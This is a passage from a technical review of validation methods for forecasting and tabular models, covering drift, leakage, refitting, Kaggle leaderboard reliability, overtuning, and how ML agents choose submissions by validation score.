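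Dropping five rows on each side of a block made almost no difference. A block had about 800 rows, and the model used the last five values to predict the next one, so only a few rows at the edges could leak. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much purging matters when labels span many days, as they did in Li's pure-noise experiment.

A forecaster can't learn from simulations which of these patterns to expect. Hornung and colleagues deliberately continued their drift through the last two seasons, because otherwise the error in the ninth and tenth seasons would have been the same. They acknowledge that realistic scenarios are hard to construct, since nobody has surveyed how drift usually looks in real applications. They also expect the latest holdout to work for abrupt drift, because the most recent data resemble the data that come next. That holds only if the jump came before the holdout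 period.

### Real series

Tests on real data settle part of the question, though each series has only one future. Cerqueira and colleagues ran their eleven schemes on 62 real series of about 950 to 3,000 values, including water use in Porto, bicycle rentals, share prices, air quality and river flows. The two best schemes both score only data later than the training data. One was the single holdout, which had done badly in the simulations, and the other was a repeated holdout, which picks ten origins at random, trains on a stretch before each and scores a stretch after it. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the later error, while the schemes that respected time order tended to overestimate it.

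A statistical test for changes over time divided the collection into two halves.

| | 31 stationary series | 31 non-stationary series |
|---|---|---|
| Best average rank | shuffled folds, then repeated holdout | the two holdout schemes |
| Shuffled folds | best | among the worst |

Bergmeir and colleagues and Cerqueira and colleagues agree that cross-validation gives better estimates than one final holdout on simulated stationary series, but they disagree about how widely this applies. Cerqueira and colleagues object that a single holdout is a weak baseline, because it uses one forecast origin while cross-validation averages ten scores, and that most earlier tests used artificial series without drift. Their own results are stronger evidence against shuffling on drifting series than for shuffling on stationary ones. In a later comparison on 174 series, repeated holdout again did best on non-stationary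 data, but on stationary data blocked folds ranked first and shuffled folds ranked near the bottom.

The scheme with a gap did not repeat its early success. Both holdout schemes ranked above it on the 62 series, and on the 174 series, walk-forward validation with a growing window ranked better without a gap than with one. These results are not evidence against a gap that matches real use, because the skipped block did not represent any gap that occurs in real use.

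The design may also have favoured the single holdout. The final model trained once on the first 70 per cent of a series and forecast the rest without retraining, so by the end of a 3,000-value series it was 900 values old. The single holdout split the training data in the same proportions, so its model was up to 630 values old. Models in the ten-block walk-forward scheme were never more than 210 values old. Model age can't be the whole explanation, because the repeated holdout also scored models no more than about 210 values old and ranked best. Average ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so the top-ranked scheme's estimates may be only slightly closer to the actual error.

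Schnaubelt measured the size of the difference between validation schemes on share prices, using large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2015. Each run took a random stretch of about five years and 250 random companies, and the model used past returns to predict whether a share would beat the median that day. Shuffled validation was again the worst, and the schemes that trained only on the past gave the lowest errors. The difference was about 10 per cent of the estimated error, which is large compared with the usual margins between competing models.

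### How error grows with the gap

The experiments so far produce one overall result for each scheme. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) instead trained models on data up to every possible cutoff and scored each model on every period. The scores form a grid, which they call a temporal drift matrix, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each scored period. Their tasks were classifying a century of American school portraits by sex, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, and sorting scientific abstracts by subject. None of these tasks is time-series forecasting, but all their datasets contain real drift over many years.

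One of the review models, a small recurrent neural network, is an example of this pattern. The errors are squared errors on the star scale, averaged so that each star rating counts equally.

| Trained up to | Error in that half-year | Average error afterwards | Later half-years scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | 0.790 | 1.073 | 19 |
| First half of 2017 | 0.644 | 0.765 | 13 |
| First half of 2020 | 0.627 | 0.715 | 7 |
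| First half of 2023 | 0.627 | 0.691 | 1 |

Even one half-year after the last cutoff, the error was 10 per cent higher. The increase was 36 per cent for the earliest cutoff, but that model had both the least training data and the longest period to forecast, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

The growth in error also depended on the model and the data, so a forecaster can't assume that a rate measured on one problem will hold for another. On the portraits, convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, started with the highest accuracy and lost the most, almost 14 points on average. A small network without convolutions started much lower and lost 7 points. On the scientific abstracts, most kinds of model lost only about 3 points.

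A longer gap did not always mean a larger error. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the best network's accuracy fell from 98.8 per cent on portraits from that year to an average of 81.4 per cent on later years. But of the 21 models trained on portraits up to 1978, 18 were more accurate on later years than on 1978 itself, apparently because the 1978 portraits were harder to classify than those from the next decades.

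Holzinger and Colletti also average the grid along its diagonals, so each point on the curve shows the accuracy at a fixed distance from the cutoff. This smooths out unusual years but introduces another distortion. The portraits cover 104 usable years, so a gap of 90 years is possible only for the 14 earliest cutoffs, whose models had the smallest training sets. Part of the decline in accuracy at long gaps is therefore due to small training sets rather than the age of the model.

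The retailer could build such a grid from its own sales. The numbers below are invented.

| Last label used | Error, days 889 to 916 | Error, days 917 to 944 | Error, days 945 to 972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 832 | 23 | 27 | 25 |
| Day 860 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Day 888 | 20 | 24 | 22 |

The error in the bottom row rises from 20 to 24 and then falls to 22, because days 917 to 944 were hard to forecast for every model. Within each column, the scored days are the same, and moving the last label back by 56 days adds 3 to the error each time. To measure the effect of the gap alone, the retailer should train every model on a period of the same length and give it no sales figures from after its own cutoff.

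## Experiments on choosing and training a model

Inaccurate error estimates can still lead to the right choice of model, as long as the better model gets the lower estimate. Suppose models A and B will have average errors of 20 and 21 in the retailer's private phase. If shuffled folds give estimates of 16 and 17, both are 4 too low, but the retailer still picks A. If a single holdout gives estimates of 21 and 20.5, both are within 1 of the true errors, but the retailer picks B.

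A scheme ranks two models correctly if its two misses differ by less than the true difference between the models. Shuffled folds miss by −4 for both models, so their misses don't differ. The holdout's misses, +1 and −0.5, differ by 1.5, which is more than the true difference of 1. Leakage and drift don't affect the ranking if they shift every model's estimate equally, but they don't always. For example, a model that copies the most similar training day gains more from leaked neighbouring days than a model that fits a yearly pattern.

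### Picking the best of 50 models

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how well ten validation schemes work for choosing between models. They used 3,111 real series, of which 2,937 were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. They used each scheme to score the same 50 models, built from 11 algorithms with various settings, on the first 70 per cent of each series. They then measured how much larger the chosen model's error was on the last 30 per cent than that of the model that did best there. The table gives the median of this loss for seven of the schemes.

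| Scheme | Found the best model | Loss, all series | Loss, series under 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-forward, growing window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked folds | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Blocked folds, rows removed at the edges | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Walk-forward with a gap | 9% | 0.30% | 1.48% |
| Shuffled folds | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

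Each of the ten schemes picked the best model 7 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random pick. The low hit rate added little error, probably because many of the 50 models were the same algorithm with slightly different settings and had nearly equal errors. If the best model's error is 20, a loss of 0.28 per cent adds 0.06 and a loss of 0.58 per cent adds 0.12. But losses varied widely between series, and every scheme sometimes picked a model with a much larger error than the best one.

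The two holdout schemes were among the worst at choosing a model here, although they had given the most accurate error estimates in the earlier tests on 62 real series. A single holdout covers one stretch of time, and anything unusual about that stretch can favour the wrong model, while schemes with ten folds average over several stretches. Shuffled folds had estimated errors poorly, but they were only 0.04 points behind the best scheme at choosing a model. Leaving a gap did not help.

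Series length mattered more than the choice among the better schemes. Most schemes had losses four to five times as large on the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values as on the longer ones. The retailer has 1,000 days of data, which is right at that cutoff.

The study covers only forecasts one step ahead, on test data that directly follow the labelled data. The previous value is then available as an input and already reflects most of any change in level, so drift is less likely to change the ranking. Models that forecast tomorrow equally well can differ greatly in accuracy 84 days ahead, so the near-tie between schemes may not hold for the retailer.

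### Dated and random test sets

Evidence on longer periods comes mostly from tables in which each row is a separate, dated case, such as a house sale or a restaurant order. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collected eight industrial datasets of this kind, four from Kaggle competitions and four from the production systems of a large technology company. Of the 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks that the researchers examined, 53 probably contained drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

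Rubachev and colleagues then trained four types of model on three dated splits and three shuffled splits of each dataset, with the same number of rows in each part, and repeated every run with 15 random seeds. Scores were generally worse on the dated test sets and usually varied more from run to run. The ranking of the models also changed. XGBoost, which adds many small decision trees one after another, clearly beat neural networks on shuffled data, but its lead shrank on most of the dated test sets. They suggest that XGBoost may have benefited from leakage between rows close in time. Comparing models on shuffled test rows would therefore overstate XGBoost's advantage on future data.

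On *Aeolus* (2025), a collection of flight delay records, splitting the data randomly instead of by date inflated the AUC of seven models by 0.057 on average. A simple neural network went from 0.600 to 0.645, a large increase given that random guessing scores 0.5.

Choosing test rows at random is appropriate for some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026), which describes a benchmark of 142 datasets, gives the example of an investigator who wants to find past frauds among old transactions. The rows to label come from the same period as the training rows, so a random split matches the task. A bank that wants to stop new frauds needs to split the data by date instead.

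### Where the validation data should come from

TabReD's protocol trains on the earlier labelled rows and uses the latest ones to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The model then predicts the test period without being trained on those latest rows. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test periods and changed only how the labelled data was split into training and validation rows. When they picked the validation rows at random instead of by date, the test scores of 11 types of model improved by 2.17 per cent on average.

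To find out why, they trained three neural networks on four date-based splits of the data. The gains in the table are increases in AUC or decreases in error, averaged over the eight datasets and three models.

| Training data | Validation data | Gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| an older stretch | soon after the training data | |
| the same older stretch | the latest days before the test | 0.59% |
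| a stretch closer to the test | the latest days before the test | 2.21% |
| the same closer stretch | older days, before the training data | 1.30% |

Only the validation data differ between the first and second rows. In the first row, the validation days follow soon after the training data but the test days come much later, so validation favours models that fit the near future. Making the training-to-validation interval more like the training-to-test interval gained 0.59 per cent. Training on data closer to the test, with the same validation days, gained another 1.62 per cent. Validating on older data instead of the latest days then lost 0.91 per cent, which is less than the gain from fresher training data, and it frees the latest days for training.

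Cai and Ye's final split uses this trade. It trains on everything up to the start of the test period and validates on older days that are about as far from the training data as the test days are. Across the 11 types of model, it improved on TabReD's protocol by 2.18 per cent, practically the same improvement as random splitting gave. It raised the standard deviation of the scores by only 17 per cent, compared with 154 per cent for random splitting. Part of that difference arises because the figure for random splitting combines three random divisions with 15 seeds each, while the figure for Cai and Ye's split covers one division. Still, an analyst who draws one random division faces that extra uncertainty.

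Nearly all of the 1.62 per cent average gain came from two datasets, Russian house prices and a task of predicting whether shoppers will redeem an offer. Fresher training data cut the error on house prices by 5 to 14 per cent, depending on the model. On the other six datasets, the average gain was below 0.1 per cent, and on weather forecasts all three models got slightly worse. The value of training on the latest rows therefore depends on whether a retailer's sales behave more like house prices or like the weather. The same two datasets also have the most uneven spread of rows over time. Cai and Ye kept the number of validation rows equal, so the time those rows covered varied. They regard this as the main reason why validating on older data did badly on these two datasets.

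Random validation looks less safe on larger datasets. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) increased the training data from 10,000 rows to about ten million on eight tasks, seven of them split by date. They kept the training rows the same and chose models using validation rows either from a later period or drawn at random from the training period. With later validation rows, test scores mostly held steady or improved as the training data grew, but with random ones, test scores on several tasks began to get worse at around a million training rows, even though scores on historical data kept improving. The harm was greater for neural networks than for LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. Validation on historical rows favoured ever larger networks, but beyond a moderate size the extra capacity hardly improved scores on later periods. Cai and Ye may have seen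 no such harm because their datasets had only 28,000 to 424,000 rows.

### Two uses for the latest data

The latest labelled days are usually the best guide to how models will perform next, so they are the best validation data. They are also the best training data because they most resemble the test period. A single fit can use them for only one purpose, since a model's score on days it has trained on is a poor measure of how well it forecasts. *Assessing the Impact* (2021), a paper on demand forecasts for a revenue management system, describes the same difficulty, where the model's settings are hard to choose because it has to train on the last observed data before the test period.

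Much of the conflict disappears if the retailer chooses the settings and trains the final model in separate fits. It can select settings on folds with the right timing and then train a new model on all 1,000 days. Early stopping complicates the final fit. Boosted trees add one tree after another, and neural networks go through the training data many times (each pass is an epoch). Analysts usually stop training when the error on validation data no longer falls, but a final fit on all the data leaves no validation data to measure that error.

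*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, does a final refit on the training and validation data together for models that need no validation data during training. Its boosted trees and neural networks never train on their validation data. If the validation data were the most recent, these models would be out of date from the start.

| Approach | Latest days train the final model? | What sets the training length | Main weakness |
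|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest holdout, no refit | no | the latest days | the model is older when it forecasts |
| Refit on everything | yes | earlier fits | the final model has no validation score |
| Validate on the oldest days | yes | the oldest days | conditions may have changed since |
| Average models from blocked folds | most of them do | each fold's held-out days | each model misses one stretch |

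### Refitting on everything

Refitting is common in forecasting. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), for example, tunes models of geomagnetic activity on the last 20 per cent of the training interval and then retrains them on the whole interval. Few studies have directly tested whether this helps.

In *Better by Default*, Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) ran one of the few experiments comparing bagging with refitting. They divided the labelled data into five random folds. Bagging trained five models on four folds each, stopped each model according to its error on the fifth, and averaged their forecasts. Refitting trained one or five models on all the data, with a training length taken from the folds. For LightGBM, refitting was mostly better than bagging. According to *Beyond IID*, which reviews these results, five models clearly beat one under either approach. For RealMLP,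 a neural network, five bagged models beat a single refitted one, but five refitted models were mostly better than five bagged ones.

There are two reasons to be cautious. Holzmüller and colleagues used preset settings instead of tuning each model to each dataset, and they say tuning might change the result. Their data also had no time order, so the refit gained more rows but not more recent ones. Under drift, the refit should help more, because the rows it adds are the latest. Cai and Ye's 1.62 per cent is indirect evidence for this, because they compared ways of splitting the data, not a refit against no refit. *Beyond IID* calls the best combination of early stopping, tuning and refitting an open question. It also mentions another test in which refitting won, but that test compared refitting with a single model trained on 70 per cent of the data, and the tuning method changed at the same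 time.

Refitting on recent data does not always stop old data from lowering test scores. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko also tested tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take labelled rows as input and predict new rows without further training. Adding the later-period validation rows to the input improved test scores, but on some tasks the scores still declined as the number of older rows grew. Once the validation rows were part of the input, they no longer helped to decide how much old data to use.

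A forecaster can test refitting on past data. The retailer's final refit adds 84 days to the training data, so the test should do the same at an earlier origin:

1. Train the candidates on days 1 to 832, skip 28 days, and choose the settings by the errors on days 861 to 916.
2. Retrain the chosen model on days 1 to 916.
3. Score both versions, the one trained to day 832 and the one trained to day 916, on days 945 to 1,000.

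The comparison covers only one period, so a small difference between the two versions would prove little. But a much worse result from the refit would suggest a problem, such as a training length that does not suit the longer series. After the real refit, the retailer can also compare the new model's forecasts for days 1,029 to 1,084 with those of the model it replaces. If the two sets of forecasts differ greatly, the retailer should find out why before submitting.

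### Fixing the training length from the folds

If the final fit can't use early stopping, the number of trees or epochs has to come from earlier fits. The best length in any one fold is partly luck. Suppose boosted trees stop improving after 300 trees in one fold, 420 in another and 900 in a third. The median, 420, is less affected by the unusual fold than the mean, 540. Joint stopping instead averages the validation errors of all folds at each length and picks the length with the lowest average. In the tests by Holzmüller and colleagues, joint stopping worked better for a single refitted model, but letting each model stop at its own best length was slightly better when averaging five bagged models.

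*Which Past Matters?* (Chalvatzis, 2026) applied the method to forecasts of which of up to 1,000 US shares would do best over the next 5 to 120 minutes. Each month, a neural network trained on selected past months, and its error on the latest two months determined the number of epochs. A new network then trained for that many epochs on the selected months plus the latest two, and forecast the following month. The experiment covered 12 ways of choosing the training data over 22 months, for 264 refits in total. The chosen number of epochs ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 4, so two months of validation gave a very unsteady signal of how long to train.

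One group of configurations instead used the median of the best training lengths from three successive two-month validation periods. Its longest run was 9 epochs, compared with 12 for the otherwise similar group that used one period, but the forecasts did not clearly improve. Across three amounts of training data and eight horizons, the median of three gave the better average score in 13 of 24 comparisons and the single period in 10, with one tie. Chalvatzis did not test models without the refit, so the experiment shows that the procedure is workable but not how much it improves the forecasts.

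Some forecasters compromise by holding back a small early-stopping set in the final fit. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021), a study of electricity price forecasts, chose settings on a full validation year, then took its early-stopping set either at random or from the 42 weeks after the training data. Random selection keeps most of the recent weeks for training, but it puts held-out days next to training days, so their error may keep falling after forecasts of later days have started to get worse.

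### Validating backwards

Cai and Ye's split needs no refit because the final model already trains on the latest days. For the retailer, mirroring the competition would put the validation days 29 to 84 days before the first training day. If the model uses sales from 84 days earlier, validation can't start before day 85, because those figures don't exist for earlier days. The retailer could validate on days 85 to 140, skip days 141 to 168, and train on days 169 to 1,000.

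This works if drift is about as strong in one direction as in the other. Cai and Ye found that the distance between the input distributions of different periods depended mainly on how far apart the periods were, with regular seasonal patterns. Steady growth fits this assumption, because a model that predicts average sales will be too low for later days and too high for earlier ones by about the same amount. An abrupt change does not fit, so if a rival opened on day 900, validation on days 85 to 140 would not show which candidate forecasts best under the new conditions.

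Backward validation is also unsuitable for choosing some settings, such as how quickly the retailer should reduce the weight of old sales. The oldest training days are the closest to the validation period, so the scores would favour giving old data more weight, when a forecast needs the opposite. The method is safer for choosing the size of a model or the number of epochs. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) used Cai and Ye's protocol for its own tests on TabReD, but those datasets are also dated tables, not series forecast from their own past values.

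### Averaging several models

The benchmark in *Beyond IID* splits the labelled data into eight folds and trains eight models, each with a different fold held out for early stopping. It then averages their forecasts, which avoids a refit. With dated data, each fold is an unbroken interval, so seven of the eight models train on the latest eighth of the data. Averaging models from walk-forward folds would not have this advantage, because most of them train on data that ends well before the latest observations.

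The same benchmark can be compared with Cai and Ye's result for random validation. On its dated and grouped datasets (in grouped data, whole customers or hospitals are new in the test set), three types of model were tuned on either random folds or folds that matched the structure of the test. Matching folds gave better test scores in almost every case, with clear gains for linear models and LightGBM but hardly any change for a method based on randomised trees. Both versions averaged models that together had trained on all the labelled data, so random folds had no advantage from fresher training data. Random splitting did have that advantage in Cai and Ye's comparison, because TabReD's protocol withheld the latest rows. Much of its success there may therefore have come from returning those rows to training rather than from the way it chose models. The benchmark's comparison used only the first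 test split of each dataset and did not separate dated from grouped data.

Averaging also reduces the harm from choosing the wrong configuration. In Chalvatzis's experiment, an equal average of all 12 configurations ranked third or better out of 13 at every horizon, and it beat the best single configuration at three of the eight. This comparison favors the single configuration, because nobody could have known in advance which one would be best, and the best one changed with the horizon. The configuration that was best at 5 minutes, with a rank correlation of 0.019 between forecast and outcome, was the worst of the 12 at 60 minutes.

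## Records of many competitions: how often public scores mislead

In theory, entrants who submit often enough can push their public scores far from their models' true performance. Kaggle publishes the public and private scores of past submissions. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) used this data to look for such adaptive overfitting in 120 competitions and found little.

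### 120 classification competitions

All 120 competitions asked entrants to predict a category, and each received at least 1,000 submissions before its deadline. The score was accuracy (the share of correct answers) in 34 competitions, AUC in 40, and one of three other measures in the remaining 46.

In most of these competitions, Kaggle split the test rows into public and private parts at random. In the decomposition by Recht and colleagues, a random split makes the drift term zero, and a large test set keeps the sampling term small. If public scores are still consistently better than private ones, adaptive overfitting is the likely cause.

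Roelofs and colleagues examined the 34 accuracy competitions at three levels of detail.

1. They plotted private against public accuracy for all submissions. Widespread overfitting would make the points level off, with public accuracy still rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 competitions the fitted line lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. In the other one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random.
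2. They repeated this for the top tenth of submissions by public score, which are probably the most tuned. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the line stayed on the diagonal in two and strayed from it by about one percentage point in the other two. Public scores were too high in one of those and too low in the other.
3. They calculated how often chance alone would produce each gap between public and private accuracy.

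The third step uses a null model, which describes what would happen without overfitting. It randomly splits a submission's errors on the whole test set into public and private parts of the actual sizes, and finds the probability of a gap between the two scores at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, these probabilities (p-values) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The insurance-purchase contest, where public scores were too high, had 59,657 public and 139,199 private rows, and accuracy was around 55 per cent. If the rows were split at random, the gap between public and private accuracy would have a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/59,657 + 1/139,199)), or about 0.24 points. A one-point gap is about four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 public rows, 3,000 private rows and 80 per cent accuracy, the standard deviation would be about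 1.5 points, and a one-point gap could easily arise by chance.

Most of the p-value curves for the four largest competitions contained more small values than the null model predicts. The p-values were smallest for the top tenth of submissions and largest for each team's first submission. Tuning to the leaderboard would produce this pattern, but small p-values can also arise because real entrants share one split. The null model gives every submission its own random split. If hundreds of teams use the same software library, their similar models will all do slightly better on the same public rows, and the small p-values will come in clusters. Some of the other competitions had nearly evenly spread p-values, which is strong evidence that they were free of overfitting.

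Roelofs and colleagues averaged public minus private accuracy over all submissions in each competition. Apart from five outliers, the averages lay within 2 points of zero and were about as often negative as positive, while overfitting would make them mostly positive. One outlier was the robot contest. Another had only 90 public rows, and two more had only 209 and 100 private rows. The fifth had about 4,000 test rows, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so its effective sample size was far smaller.

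Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say a reliable recommendation needs broader evidence. At 80 per cent accuracy, a score on 10,000 independent rows has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. They also doubt that limits on reusing test data make results more reliable, and suspect that distribution shift is the more pressing problem. Their doubt is reasonable for large test sets with random splits, but not for a 14-day public phase, where 15 submissions can be enough to work out every hidden value.

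### What the 120 competitions leave out

The retailer's competition would not have qualified for this study, because its entrants predict amounts rather than categories. Roelofs and colleagues left such regression contests for later work, since a few submissions with extreme errors can distort the averages. Handling those submissions properly would probably require the individual predictions, but Kaggle's dataset contains only each submission's total scores. For the same reason, they based their conclusions about the 86 classification competitions not scored by accuracy on plots without error bars.

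The study also treated competitions with non-random splits, or with two stages and different test sets, as outliers that don't contradict the general pattern. That is sensible for studying overfitting, but these are the relevant cases for a forecaster. The study is good evidence that repeated submissions did little harm in large contests, but it doesn't estimate how well a public score from one period predicts a private score from the next.

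*Kaggle Chronicles* covers a wider range of competitions with a simpler measure. For each competition, it averages the absolute difference between entrants' public and private scores and divides this by the range of the public scores. The result is typically 5 to 10 per cent, but two contests had much larger differences. A share-price contest took its private scores from live data after submissions had closed, so its difference could be due to drift or overfitting. A brain-tumour contest had only about 310 samples, and its scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random submissions. Its difference is mostly due to the sample size.

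A discrepancy of 5 to 10 per cent of the range can be large, because the range depends on the worst entry. Suppose the best public error in a sales contest is 20 and an entry of all zeros has an error of 120. The range is 100, so a discrepancy of 5 per cent is 5 units, a quarter of the leader's error. The top 500 teams might all be within 5 units of each other. The measure also ignores the direction of the difference, so it does not separate overfitting from luck. *Kaggle Chronicles* does not report splits by date separately from random ones.

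### Why ranks move when scores hardly do

Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because ranks can change a lot without any overfitting. An invented example with five teams shows how.

| Team | Public accuracy | Private accuracy | Change | Public rank | Private rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.4 | 79.9 | −0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 80.3 | 80.1 | −0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 80.2 | 80.3 | +0.1 | 3 | 2 |
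| D | 80.1 | 80.0 | −0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 80.0 | 80.4 | +0.4 | 5 | 1 |

The average change is −0.06 points, and no score moves by more than 0.5, yet the first and last teams swap places. The effect is larger on a real leaderboard because more teams have similar scores. If 1,000 teams are spread evenly between 79 and 81 per cent, a team that loses half a point while the other scores stay the same drops 250 places.

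Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores but did not measure how well the public rank order matched the private one. They concluded that overfitting had not changed which submissions were among the best. For rank changes, they refer readers to an analysis of shake-ups by a Kaggle user, Trotman, and report that it mostly flags the same competitions as problematic. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, nevertheless cites their study as showing that public scores are a remarkably good guide to the private rank order.

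Top scores are often very close. *Classifier uncertainty* (2021) notes that accuracies in Kaggle contests sometimes differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a fluke could decide a prize. Blum and Hardt tested the effect of chance on scores in a photo-quality contest with 3,600 public and 8,400 private rows. They repeatedly split the private rows into random halves and rescored the top 50 submissions on each half. Each submission's score varied a lot between halves compared with the differences between submissions.

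In *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022), Varoquaux and Cheplygina made a similar comparison for eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They measured noise as how much the difference between public and private scores varied across submissions, so a shift shared by all submissions doesn't count. They compared this noise with the winner's lead over the submission at the edge of the top 10 per cent. In five contests the noise was larger than the lead. In a sixth, the drop from public to private scores was larger than the lead, which they attribute to overfitting, although a difference between the two sets of images could also cause it. The winner's lead exceeded the noise in only two contests.

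A leaderboard can also be very stable. In a contest on predicting magnetic properties of molecules, the top 37 places were the same on the public and private leaderboards. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2021) attributes this to the large, noise-free dataset. A short phase of sales data is small and noisy.

### Six forecasting competitions

Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed six contests with daily or weekly data that were much more like the retailer's. They read what the top 25 entrants in each had posted about their methods. They also compared the winners' scores with those of lower-ranked entrants and of two simple forecasts, one repeating the last value and the other the last season.

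| Competition | Periods ahead | Gap between 1st and 25th place |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales (2014) | 1 to 39 weeks | wide |
| Walmart Stormy Weather (2015) | 1 to 7 days | small |
| Rossmann (2015) | 1 to 48 days | wide |
| Wikipedia (2017) | 12 to 42 days | wide |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | 1 to 16 days | small |
| Recruit Restaurant (2018) | 1 to 39 days | small |

Bojer and Meldgaard say that chance could account for the differences in contests where the winner's lead was small. In Recruit, a classical statistical model in 33rd place had an error only 2.4 per cent above the winner's. In three contests, the winner led the runner-up by more than 2.5 per cent, so the order at the top probably reflects real skill. The better of the two simple forecasts was at least 36 per cent worse than the winner in every contest. Chance may therefore have decided who won Favorita, but not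 whether the leading entries beat a forecast that repeated last week's sales.

In all six competitions, successful entrants validated on a holdout as long as the forecast horizon. The top three teams in Favorita did this, so a single well-timed holdout was enough to win. The fourth-placed team held out some of the product series rather than a stretch of time. Another strong team chose settings using folds that kept each series whole, then measured performance on two consecutive 16-day holdouts.

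Bojer and Meldgaard were surprised that the teams in 7th and 8th place in Recruit used ordinary shuffled folds. Experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues make this less surprising, because shuffled folds estimated errors poorly but chose models nearly as well as the best schemes. The scores of Recruit's top 25 teams were also so close that finishing 7th is weak evidence for any method.

A review of leading entries can show that a validation scheme is good enough to win with, but not that it works better than another, because the review leaves out teams that used the same scheme and placed poorly. Many of the top 25 did not describe their methods. The organisers did not release the test data, so Bojer and Meldgaard could not test whether the differences between solutions were larger than chance would produce. There is even less evidence on gaps, because only the Wikipedia contest had one, of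 11 days. Stormy Weather was not strictly forecasting, because entrants had data from after the days they predicted.

Bojer and Meldgaard expected more overfitting to the holdouts, which entrants used repeatedly to choose inputs and settings. They suggest that the public leaderboard prevented it by acting as a second, small validation set. If an entrant's holdout score improves while the public score gets worse, that is a warning that the holdout is no longer reliable. Using the leaderboard as this kind of check is much safer than using it to choose models. The drawback is that Kaggle did not release the public labels for retraining, so the final model had to forecast further ahead than it would have with the latest data.

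### Tuning against a private validation score

A forecaster without a leaderboard can still overfit by trying hundreds of settings on the same validation data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of tuning records to see how often this does harm. Each record gave the validation and test scores of many settings for one model on one dataset.

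They define overtuning as the test error of the final settings minus the lowest test error among the settings that were in the lead at some point during the search. To get relative overtuning, they divide this by the largest improvement in test error that tuning had achieved over the default settings. Suppose the default settings have a test error of 20, and the search finds settings with a test error of 18. It later switches to others that look better in validation but have a test error of 19. Overtuning is 1, and relative overtuning is 1/(20 − 18), or 0.5, because half the gain has been lost. A value above 1 means that the final settings are worse than the default.

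Excluding the 38.5 per cent of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score, about 60 per cent of runs had no overtuning, and 70 per cent had relative overtuning below 0.1. But in about 10 per cent it was above 1, meaning the first setting tried had a better test score than the one the search chose. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and more than 15 per cent had severe overtuning. Small datasets were a particular concern.

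These results are compatible with those of Roelofs and colleagues, because an error too small to matter in a score can still lead to choosing the wrong one of several nearly equal settings. The searches in this part of the analysis tried settings at random or from a fixed list, without adapting to earlier scores, so picking the best of many noisy scores was enough to cause the harm.

It is less clear how much tuning on the test data harms comparisons between models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) accepts that large-scale evidence points to little adaptive overfitting, but notes that earlier studies had not isolated the case where every model being compared is tuned on the test set.

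### AI agents as entrants

AI agents now enter such competitions by writing and running their own code. They can try far more solutions than a human team and usually choose among them by validation score, so their results offer a new test of how reliable that score is. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that the validation score identified the solution that did better on test data only 72.2 per cent of the time. The paper attributes these errors to distribution shift and overfitting to the validation data, although noise in comparisons between nearly equal solutions would also cause them.

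Earlier work had found that choosing the final submission by its test score, which no real entrant can do, would raise the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. It had also found that performance declined when agents searched for longer, which looked like overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, investigated the cause on 30 past Kaggle competitions. They suspected noise instead, because the agents scored their own solutions on validation splits that changed from one solution to the next. A lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could put a poor solution in the lead.

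They therefore fixed one random split of the labelled data. The agents trained on 80 per cent, the search used scores on another 10 per cent, and the last 10 per cent was used only to choose the final submission. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the labels it used. The table gives the average percentile on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

| Validation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
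|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves on changing splits | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One fixed, hidden split | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed split, longer searches helped. Choosing the final submission by the 10 per cent of the data that had guided the search was almost as good as choosing it by the untouched 10 per cent. This suggests that the agents were not overfitting to the search data, since overfitting should have made the untouched data clearly better for choosing. The agents still scored about 4 percentile points below what a perfect choice would have achieved. The percentiles are best used to compare methods, because *KompeteAI* (2025) found that agents won medals more often on this kind of reconstructed leaderboard than on Kaggle's real ones.

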